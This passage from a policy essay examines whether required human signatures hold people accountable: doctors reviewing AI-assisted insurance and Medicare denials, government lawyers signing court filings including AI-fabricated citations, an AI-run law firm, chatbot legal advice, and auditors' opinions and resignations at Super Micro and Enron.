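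There is little evidence yet on whether these laws work. Arizona's is five months old, and no fine under SB 1120's AI provisions appears to have become public. The older record is discouraging. Cigna ran PXDX for more than a decade while many states already required a doctor to review refusals, and it was reporters who exposed it. State insurance laws also don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most Americans insured through an employer are in such plans.

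None of the four laws described here requires insurers to publish how long their doctors spend on each denial or how often the doctors overrule the software. Insurers already have some of this information, as Cigna's scorecards show. A regulator could use it to spot a doctor who gets through 3,000 cases a day, and wouldn't have to prove what the doctor was thinking.

### Medicare's trial of AI authorization

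While states were restricting AI in coverage denials, the federal government began paying companies to use it. Traditional Medicare had rarely asked doctors to get approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 it started a six-year trial, WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there seek approval for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. Those who don't ask first face a review before Medicare pays.

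Private companies review the requests with AI. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS pays each company a percentage of the money its reviews save, so a refusal can earn the company a fee. The company loses that fee if the patient or provider wins an appeal, and it must pay to reconsider a refused request each time the doctor resubmits it.

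CMS also cuts the pay of companies that decide slowly or inaccurately, but only by 5–10%. That figure comes from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since CMS chose to run the experiment on services it thought doctors overused.

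Delays were a clearer failure. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one answer took 83. Approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took an average of 15 to 20 days in April, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed approval.

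Much of this had to do with a rushed launch. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request in the meantime. Because the rules let software approve requests but not refuse them, unfinished software did less harm than it might have. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS had sent warning letters to four of the six companies by March. In one, the agency told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The letters do not show whether any patient lost care they needed.

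The trial appears to have reduced use of the targeted services. A *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), compared the six trial states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the trial states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by 22% in the trial states and by 4% elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out hardly changed, which suggests that the trial caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the procedures patients did not receive would have been wasteful.

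The study also can't show what the clinicians' reviews added. Patients might have gone without injections because a clinician judged the injections unnecessary, because the clinician accepted whatever the software suggested, or because their own doctors gave up on the paperwork. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often clinicians overruled the software when it recommended refusal, and CMS does not appear to have published that. CMS and one of the companies declined to explain how the company's algorithm works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*.

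Congress has not settled the trial's future. In May its audit office, the GAO, ruled in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. A House committee voted in June to cut off the trial's funding, but in July the Senate defeated an attempt to repeal it, 50 to 46. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

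### Do doctors catch the software's mistakes?

Researchers have tested automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

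In a larger randomised study published the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians, most of them doctors, written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. This should have exposed the bias, but it made no significant difference.

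Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a trial in Pakistan reported in 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Those who received correct advice throughout scored 85% on average, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained errors in three cases.

A fourth experiment is closer to the conditions of an insurance review. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 7% figure is much lower than the one in the mammogram study, perhaps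 because the experts had already committed to an answer, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

None of these doctors was reviewing insurance claims, and the researchers made the software err far more often than a company would tolerate. In ordinary use errors are rarer, which may make doctors less alert to them. The participants also had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, whereas an insurer's medical director may be judged on a scorecard, and agreeing with a recommended denial is quicker than writing a case against it. The experiments therefore probably understate the problem in insurance. However, all four concern diagnosis or measurement, and doctors may defer to software more readily on those than on what a patient needs.

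### What the doctor is there to do

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. Under WISeR, for example, CMS can answer complaints about AI refusals by saying that a licensed clinician makes the final decision, without showing that the clinician changes any outcomes. Green wants agencies to produce evidence beforehand that their form of oversight works, and to put the plan to public review.

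The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the overseer. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them with a situation they did not understand.

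Arizona's abandoned provision on unprofessional conduct could have put medical directors in that position. A doctor whose employer expects thousands of decisions a day can't review them properly, and a medical board would have punished the doctor for a workload the company set. California fines the insurer, which decides how many doctors to hire. But doctors shouldn't be completely protected, because they are not as helpless as Elish's pilots. They know they haven't opened the file and can decline to sign. The threat of discipline might also help a reluctant doctor refuse an employer's demands.

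The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism but would keep humans involved. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that legislators often require a human without saying what that person should do. The person might be there to correct errors, take responsibility, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down. These jobs need different arrangements, so legislators should say which one they want and give the person the means to do it.

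If legislators want insurers' doctors to correct errors, they could have regulators test those doctors by secretly including cases where the recommended answer is known to be wrong. For accountability, California's rule that each refusal must include a name and telephone number is a reasonable start. It gives the patient's doctor someone to argue with, though that person may have to defend a decision that software made.

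Slowing refusals down is the purpose of review that depends least on the reviewer's alertness. If every refusal takes a doctor ten minutes, an insurer has to decide whether saving $135 is worth the doctor's time, even if the doctor always agrees with the software. Insurers would then pay for more unnecessary tests, and premiums would rise somewhat. So far, WISeR has slowed the patients and doctors who ask for treatment much more than the companies that refuse it.

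## Government lawyers: the signature on a court filing

A judge can summon the lawyer who signed a court filing and ask whether it is true, whereas few people outside an insurance company ever question the doctor who signed a denial. To convict someone, or to keep holding an immigrant who has challenged his detention, the American government must persuade a court. It can address a court only through a lawyer, so if the act is contested, it needs a lawyer who is willing to sign the filing.

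### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*) requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and motion in a federal civil case. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The court must strike out an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment; that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it; that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation; and that the evidence supports any denials. A judge can penalise a lawyer for signing carelessly, but not just for turning out to be wrong. Lawyers often sign without thinking about what they are committing to, according to Richmond's *The Deceptively Simple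 Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025).

Criminal cases have separate rules, which require a signature but not the same list of promises. Prosecutors are bound instead by the duty of candour, which also applies in civil cases. Under this duty, lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any they have made. A federal statute requires government lawyers to follow the ethics rules of the states where they practise.

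The duty of candour sometimes works against the client. In a lawsuit over immigration arrests at courthouses, government lawyers admitted a late and embarrassing error to the judge and blamed it on the immigration agency, ICE (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Blames ICE for 'Regrettable Error' in Immigration Suit*). Lawyers can also lose their jobs for being candid. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, told a judge that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake. The department suspended Reuveni the next day and later fired him.

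### The order to drop the Adams case

In September 2024 a grand jury charged Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and seeking illegal foreign campaign contributions. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered the federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the charges. Bove had not assessed the evidence. He said the case was tainted by its timing and by publicity from the prosecutors' former chief, and was distracting Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wanted it dismissed "without prejudice", which would let the Justice Department bring the charges again, and he planned a review after the mayoral election that November.

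Danielle Sassoon, who had led the Manhattan office for three weeks, refused in a letter to the attorney general on 12 February, published as the *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025). She wrote that a prosecutor should not trade leniency for political help, and that leaving the charges open would threaten Adams with prosecution if his help disappointed. Nobody in the department had told her they doubted his guilt. She saw no good-faith argument for the motion, so she could not argue for it before a judge without breaking her duty of candour. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if the attorney general would not reconsider.

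Bove accepted her resignation the next day and wrote that she had no discretion to interpret the Constitution in a way that conflicted with an elected president's policies. He also put two of the case's prosecutors on leave and moved the case to Washington, where five lawyers who ran or worked in the department's Public Integrity Section resigned. Hagan Scotten, one of the Manhattan prosecutors, resigned on 14 February. In his *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, he corrected the mistaken impression that he had defied an order, since nobody had asked him to file the motion, but he agreed with Sassoon's refusal.

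Bove then gave the remaining Public Integrity lawyers an hour to decide which of them would file the motion. One agreed, reportedly to protect the others. The motion reached the court that evening, signed by Edward Sullivan from the section, a senior official named Antoinette Bacon, and Bove.

In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 2 April, Judge Dale Ho found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted improperly, and thought the department's claim that the case was tainted was probably a pretext. Adams and his lawyers denied having made a deal, but Ho wrote that everything about the case "smacks of a bargain". He still dismissed the charges, and made the dismissal permanent so that the government could not pressure the mayor by threatening to bring them again.

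### What the refusals changed

The refusals delayed the motion by four days and ended at least seven careers in the department, but they did not save the prosecution. Ho explained that if one prosecutor seeks a dismissal for bad reasons, a court can refuse and the department can give the case to somebody else. But if the department itself wants to stop, no judge can force it to prosecute.

The letters did affect what the judge knew. Both sides wanted the case dismissed, so normally nobody would have argued against dismissal. Outside groups gave Ho the letters, and he quoted Sassoon's at length. He might have reached the same result without them, because both Adams and Paul Clement, a lawyer Ho appointed to advise him independently, had asked for a permanent dismissal. The ruling removed the threat that Sassoon had objected to, but was also better for Adams than what Bove had proposed.

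The refusals also made it clearer who was responsible. The motion needed only one lawyer's signature, and Bove could have signed it on the first day. He pressed career prosecutors to sign instead, perhaps because their names would have made the motion look routine. Lat argued in *S.D.N.Y. U.S. Attorney Resigns Over The Eric Adams Case* that the president would now have to take political responsibility for the decision. The episode did Bove no obvious harm, since the Senate confirmed him as an appeals judge that July.

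Refusing can achieve more when the government wants a court to act against someone. In September 2025 the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, who had reportedly resisted charging the former FBI director James Comey, left under pressure. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had never been a prosecutor before, and no other prosecutor signed Comey's indictment. That November a judge ruled that her appointment was unlawful and threw out the indictment, and the government appealed. If a career prosecutor with valid authority had also signed, the indictment might have survived that challenge.

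The government's brief in the Adams case, quoted in emptywheel's *Emil Bove Calls Resignation in Face of Unethical Order Misconduct* (2025), argued that prosecutors hold power only because the president delegates it through the attorney general, so their resignations were no reason to question the motion. This is a fair objection to prosecutors who try to run their own policy, much like the objection to medical boards that obstruct executions. But Sassoon resigned rather than tell a judge something she did not believe, and she did not claim a right to keep the case going.

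### Robodebt and advice that nobody had to follow

A government can ignore a lawyer's advice more easily than it can do without a required signature. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures, so the software spread a year's income evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If recipients could not produce old payslips to correct the average, the government could treat the apparent overpayment as a debt.

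Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In 2018 an outside firm, Clayton Utz, wrote similar advice, which officials left in draft. Some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals also ruled against averaged debts. The government did not appeal those rulings to a higher court, where it would have had to defend its method publicly. The notices kept going out because no lawyer had to sign them.

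The government was eventually forced to take a position when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and the government conceded the case in November.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the commission's figures, the government expected to save about A$4.7 billion but saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The Federal Court had earlier put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

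It is less certain that requiring a signature would have prevented this. The government could have looked for a lawyer who disagreed with the others, or had a lawyer approve notices in bulk. When an earlier claimant sued, officials cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on the method. But a lawyer asked to certify each debt would have had a reason to insist on an answer to the 2014 warning.

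### Too few lawyers to sign

The Justice Department has lost many lawyers since January 2025. Its immigration litigation office is down by about a third, or at least 100 lawyers, according to *DOJ's Office of Immigration Litigation Faces Severe Attorney Shortage* by Hidalgo, who works for an immigrant-rights group. In *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They're Federal Prosecutors*, McSwane and Rebala (2026) identified more than 50 new prosecutors with under three years' experience, nearly 20 of whom had passed the bar exam within the past year. Some of the lawyers who left had refused orders, while others were fired or found better jobs, so the number of departures doesn't show how many lawyers refused.

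The work has grown at the same time. More than 97,000 detained immigrants have filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a federal judge to decide whether their detention is lawful, according to a November memo reported in Backus's *Trump's DOJ Attacks Federal Judges Amid Ramped-Up Deportation Push* (2026). The government lost about 84% of more than 27,000 rulings counted by Politico, according to *A 160% Surge in Habeas Cases Is Straining One Federal Prosecutor's Office* (2026) by Justice Connection, a network of former department lawyers.

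On 26 October 2026 Charles Floyd, the acting US attorney for western Washington, told the district's chief judge that his office could no longer send a lawyer to every habeas case brought by an immigration detainee. A judge then freed a detainee whose petition the government had not answered, according to The Dispute Index's *Western Washington prosecutors stop defending many ICE habeas cases* (2026). But the judges worried that without a government lawyer in the case, nobody would pass on their release orders and make sure officials carried them out. Three weeks later Floyd agreed to assign lawyers to all the cases again, as ABC News' *Government lawyers again being assigned in Seattle-area immigration detention cases* (2026) reports. In one of them, his office filed a short paper saying it would not contest the petition.

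A judge needs the government's lawyer partly as someone to question. When a judge in New Jersey demanded an account of the government's conduct, Justice Department lawyer Jordan Fox listed 56 violations of court orders in 547 immigration cases, according to Above the Law's *DOJ Tries Acting Normal in New Jersey* (2026).

Overworked lawyers may sign filings without thinking much about the case. Bobby Painter, who represents detainees in Texas, complained in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Immigration Agenda Upends West Texas US Attorney's Office* that the government's responses often ignored the facts of individual cases. Painter is an opponent, but one of the government's own lawyers said something similar. Julie Le, on loan from the Department of Homeland Security to prosecutors in Minnesota, told a judge in February that she was untrained and overwhelmed, and that "this job sucks". The Justice Department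 soon ended her assignment (Bloomberg Law's *US Attorneys Decry Resource Strain From Migrant Detention Cases*).

So far the department has mainly covered the work by reassigning staff. It ordered nearly all its antitrust lawyers to help, according to CBS News' *DOJ's No. 3 orders antitrust lawyers to assist with immigration detention lawsuits*. FedScoop found that the department's inventory of AI systems lists only one for the US attorneys' offices, a generative tool from Palantir that organises case records. There is no good evidence that the department has officially used AI to replace lawyers who left, though some of its lawyers have used it to write briefs.

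### Ten thousand documents a month

Mass signing caused a scandal in 2010 without any AI. In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and must prove who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes. Lenders usually did this with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed to know the records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, admitted under oath that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one every working minute, and did not check most of what he was swearing to.

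Stephan was not a licensed professional, but lawyers filed his affidavits with the courts. After lawyers for homeowners exposed the practice, GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures in many states. In 2012 five of these lenders agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

The courts were relying on the affidavits to identify any borrowers who had not fallen behind, and often nobody had checked. Lenders still called the affidavits a technical problem because most of the borrowers had fallen behind, which was probably true.

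New York's chief judge, Jonathan Lippman, responded by requiring another signature. From October 2010, lenders' lawyers had to affirm personally that they had taken reasonable steps to check the papers, including speaking to somebody at the lender. New foreclosure cases in the state then fell sharply. Lenders had other reasons to slow down at the time, but the drop suggests that some lawyers would not sign the affirmation based on the documents they had. A second signature did little at a busy British clinic that treated it as a formality, but Lippman's rule specified exactly what lawyers had to check and exposed them to discipline if they lied about it.

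### Invented citations

Lawyers can now sign unchecked briefs written by generative AI, which look finished but may cite cases that don't exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief containing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the entries involve people without a lawyer.

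Government lawyers have also filed fake citations. Two lawyers for the city of New Orleans resigned after filing a motion with nine of them, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*. In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan concluded that AI had probably produced a precedent the government cited in a detention case (Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'*). The judge could find neither the case nor the words quoted from it, but only warned the lawyers, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up*.

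Justice Department lawyer Rudy Renfer faced worse consequences. He told a North Carolina judge that he had accidentally lost a draft, panicked and had AI rewrite it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that he had knowingly submitted fabricated quotations and publicly reprimanded him. The court would ordinarily have imposed a harsher sanction, but he had already lost his job. He had been a federal prosecutor for 17 years, so inexperience does not explain the error.

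In November the department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two unnamed lawyers for possible professional discipline over their use of AI. The conduct included putting confidential documents into a public AI system and misleading a judge about how AI errors had got into a filing (ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026)).

In each of these cases, the signature did not prevent the mistake, but it gave the judge someone to hold responsible. Invented cases are unusually easy to catch because anyone can look them up. A brief that cites real cases but misjudges the facts can escape notice, and automation bias makes the lawyer signing it less likely to spot the problem. The published cases therefore probably understate how often lawyers sign AI's work without checking it.

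The Justice Department is trying to limit who can discipline its lawyers. In May 2026 it sued the office that disciplines lawyers in Washington, D.C., over that office's cases against federal officials (De Haan's *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*, 2026). It also proposed a rule that would let the attorney general seek to suspend state investigations of its lawyers (Bloomberg Government's *Under Trump, DOJ Makes Errors in Court, Testing Judges' Patience*). The attorneys general of 20 states objected that the department was trying to put federal lawyers beyond local discipline (Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*). If the department succeeds, its lawyers would face less risk for signing a false statement and more for refusing to sign one.

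### A law firm run on AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims courts. Its software reads the invoice, writes to the debtor for as little as £2, and can prepare a claim and the papers for a hearing. Many small businesses write off such debts because a solicitor would cost more than they could recover.

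Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. The regulator also required the client to approve each step and barred the software from suggesting case law, where invented citations are most likely. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample.

If solicitors checked only a sample of its work, Garfield would come close to replacing them, much as in the later phases of Utah's prescription trial. But a solicitor could still lose their licence, whereas Utah has promised not to discipline the doctors in its trial for lending their names. In England, the claimant or a lawyer must also sign a statement that the contents of a claim form are true, and anyone who signs without honestly believing it can be jailed for contempt of court. Garfield's arrangement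 best suits simple debts, where the client knows whether the customer paid. A solicitor who is responsible for thousands of unread letters relies on the software, the client's honesty and the insurer.

### Chatbots that give legal advice

General chatbots give legal advice with no licensed lawyer responsible for it. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a claim she had settled and drafting many of her court filings. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

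New York's S7263, a bill from state senator Kristen Gonzalez, would make companies liable for this kind of advice. It covers any "substantive" response in law, medicine and several other licensed professions that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for the harm they suffered, and a company could not avoid liability by telling them that they were talking to a machine.

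Supporters can point out that a person who gave the same advice without a licence might be committing a crime. A chatbot's confident answer can lead someone to miss a deadline or abandon a good claim. The company can add a disclaimer at no expense and leave the user to bear the loss.

Critics worry that companies would make their chatbots refuse all legal questions. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poorer Americans got little or no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil problems. A tenant who asks a chatbot what an eviction notice means may have no lawyer to ask. Lawyers also gain from a rule that keeps out a cheap competitor, as doctors did from theirs.

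Because users could recover only for actual harm, accurate advice should cost a company little. The larger problem is that liability depends on whether the advice counts as practising law, not on whether it was good, and lawyers have argued for decades about what counts. A law that held companies liable for careless advice on any subject would protect the tenant without discouraging correct answers. Courts would then have to decide how careful a chatbot must be, which they have barely begun to do.

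### If no lawyer had to sign

Courts already accept papers without a lawyer's signature from people who represent themselves. Those people sign the papers themselves, though, and a judge can question and penalise them. Companies and government agencies generally have to use a lawyer, so abolishing the requirement would affect them most.

Suppose the Justice Department could use software to answer detention petitions, with no lawyer signing the answers. The lawyer shortage in western Washington would disappear. A program that read each file might write a better answer than a tired lawyer who pastes in standard arguments, and it could check every citation against a database. Some cases might finish sooner.

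But the shortage also limited the government. With too few lawyers for every case, Floyd had to choose which detentions were worth defending, and the government would probably have lost many of the others. If AI made filings free and unlimited, the government could contest every petition, including those it would probably lose. Detainees' lawyers could use AI too, so judges might receive far more filings from both sides and rely on software to read them.

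Judges could fine the agency for false statements, but taxpayers would pay the fine. Judges could also summon an official, but that official might know nothing about the case. A future official in Bove's position would not need to find a willing prosecutor or sign the motion himself, and nobody would write letters like the ones that told Judge Ho what had happened.

A narrower change would keep most of these protections. Courts could let the government concede a case without a lawyer, as Floyd's office in effect wanted to do, but require a lawyer's signature on any paper that asks a judge to keep someone locked up. Similarly, in Medicare's trial, software may approve a treatment but only a clinician may refuse one. The court would still need a named official to carry out any release it ordered.

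## Company audits: the auditor's opinion and resignation

Investors can rarely question the managers who prepared a company's accounts, so the law makes companies hire an outside auditor to check the accounts first. In the United States, Congress introduced this requirement in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, for companies that sell shares to the public. At a Senate hearing, the accountants' representative Arthur Carter argued against having government auditors do the work. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress left audits to private firms, which the companies choose and pay.

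Few people object morally to companies publishing accounts, so disputes over audits are more about trust and money than morals. An auditor applies accounting rules and isn't supposed to ask whether the business deserves to succeed. Audits are therefore a test of whether accountability and the capacity to refuse are effective when moral filtering hardly matters. If auditors approve accounts they should have rejected, moral disagreement isn't the reason.

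### What the opinion asserts

An auditor with no serious objection gives a clean or "unqualified" opinion. In the United States, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under accepted accounting rules. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that no such misstatement remains, a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor does not vouch that the company is well run, though investors often assume otherwise.

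An auditor who won't give a clean opinion has several options.

| Response | What the auditor is saying |
|---|---|
| Qualified opinion | The accounts are fair except for a specified problem |
| Adverse opinion | The accounts as a whole are not fair |
| Disclaimer | There was too little evidence to form an opinion |
| Report to the regulator | The company has probably broken the law and its board has not dealt with it |
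| Resignation | The auditor will not finish the work |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor gives a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. A company that expects one of these will usually change its figures instead, so most successful refusals happen in private, while the auditor and the company are arguing over a draft. But if the auditor resigns, a listed company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements between them.

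### EY resigns from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that makes servers for AI, hired Ernst & Young (EY) to audit its accounts for the year to June 2024. It would have been EY's first audit of the company. In 2020, Super Micro had paid $17.5 million to settle SEC allegations about its earlier accounting.

In late July 2024 EY told the Super Micro directors who oversaw the audit that it was concerned about governance, transparency and internal controls (the checks a company uses to catch its own errors). The board appointed a special committee to investigate. In August Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), accused Super Micro of manipulating its accounts, and the company delayed its annual report.

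EY resigned in October, before the committee had finished. According to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management".

EY had questioned whether the company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". The phrase is almost word for word the first principle of the framework that most American companies use to assess their internal controls, though it sounds like a moral judgement. EY also had a practical reason to care about honesty, because auditors can't independently check everything managers tell them.

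Super Micro disclosed the resignation on 30 October. Its shares fell 33% that day, from about $49 to $33.07, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. EY had not published any evidence of fraud, but investors took the resignation itself as bad news because audit firms seldom leave a large client halfway through an audit.

The special committee, helped by outside lawyers and forensic accountants, reported on 2 December. It had analysed more than nine million documents and interviewed 68 witnesses, and found no misconduct by managers or the board. It said the facts it examined did not support EY's conclusions, according to Wollman and Ford (2024), in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*. Data Center Dynamics reports that the committee found no problems in the 52 sales it checked, and defended the rehiring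 of nine people who had left after an earlier accounting scandal. The committee acknowledged some lapses, including that nobody had told EY before the company took on its former finance chief as a consultant. It held the current finance chief mainly responsible and recommended replacing him.

By then Super Micro had a new auditor, BDO, a smaller firm than EY. In February 2025 BDO issued a clean opinion on the accounts but an adverse one on the company's internal controls, CFO Dive reports. The SEC accepts accounts with that kind of adverse opinion. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, compared it to finding that someone had left a house unlocked overnight but nothing had been stolen. The company did not have to correct any earlier accounts. Its shares rose to $51.11, slightly above their price before the resignation, but the delay had raised the interest rate on some of its debt to 3.5%,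 according to Fortune (2025).

So far the evidence supports EY on the controls and Super Micro on the figures. The committee's findings deserve some caution because the board that EY distrusted appointed the committee, but BDO's clean opinion also supports the figures. CFO Dive reported in May 2026 that the control weaknesses were still there in March. Also in March, prosecutors charged a co-founder over an alleged scheme to divert servers worth billions of dollars to China. He has not been convicted, and the charges do not show that EY was right about the accounts.

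EY's refusal had consequences that a doctor's refusal to certify rarely has. It cost Super Micro's shareholders billions of dollars on paper in one day and put the company at risk of losing its stock market listing. Yet Super Micro replaced EY within a month. The refusal did EY relatively little harm, because EY had never approved the company's accounts and so had no past opinions to defend.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

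Arthur Andersen had been auditing Enron, a Houston energy company, for about 16 years when Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits through partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Andersen knew about many of these partnerships. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from the account.

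That November Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen employees had already shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had almost no staff left. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron.

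Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Until then, those auditors had largely policed themselves. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge to change every five years. A committee of the company's independent directors now hires the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fees.

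### Why the client's money matters

In his theory of gatekeeper liability, Kraakman assumed that an auditor has too much to lose to help one client cheat. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by that reasoning Andersen should have refused to help Enron cheat. In a 2002 essay and his book *Gatekeepers* (2006), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to explain why it didn't refuse.

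Coffee thought that by the late 1990s auditors had less to fear from approving bad accounts and more to gain. In 1994 the Supreme Court stopped investors from suing people who had merely assisted a fraud, and the next year Congress made suits against auditors harder to win. Meanwhile, audit firms were earning much more from consulting. A company that fired its auditor over a disagreement had to disclose it and might attract the SEC's attention, but managers could punish a stubborn auditor by cutting the audit firm's consulting work without anyone outside noticing.

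The firm and its partners also had different interests. Andersen had thousands of clients, but the partner in charge of Enron's audit had built his career on that one client. He stood to lose more from offending Enron than he expected to lose from an accounting scandal that might never happen.

Coffee pointed out that American companies corrected their published profits about 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and 156 times in 2000. The increase fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, because the SEC had become stricter about accounting in the late 1990s and a booming stock market gave managers more reason to exaggerate profits. Coffee himself thought the boom mattered, because investors who are making money don't reward a cautious auditor.

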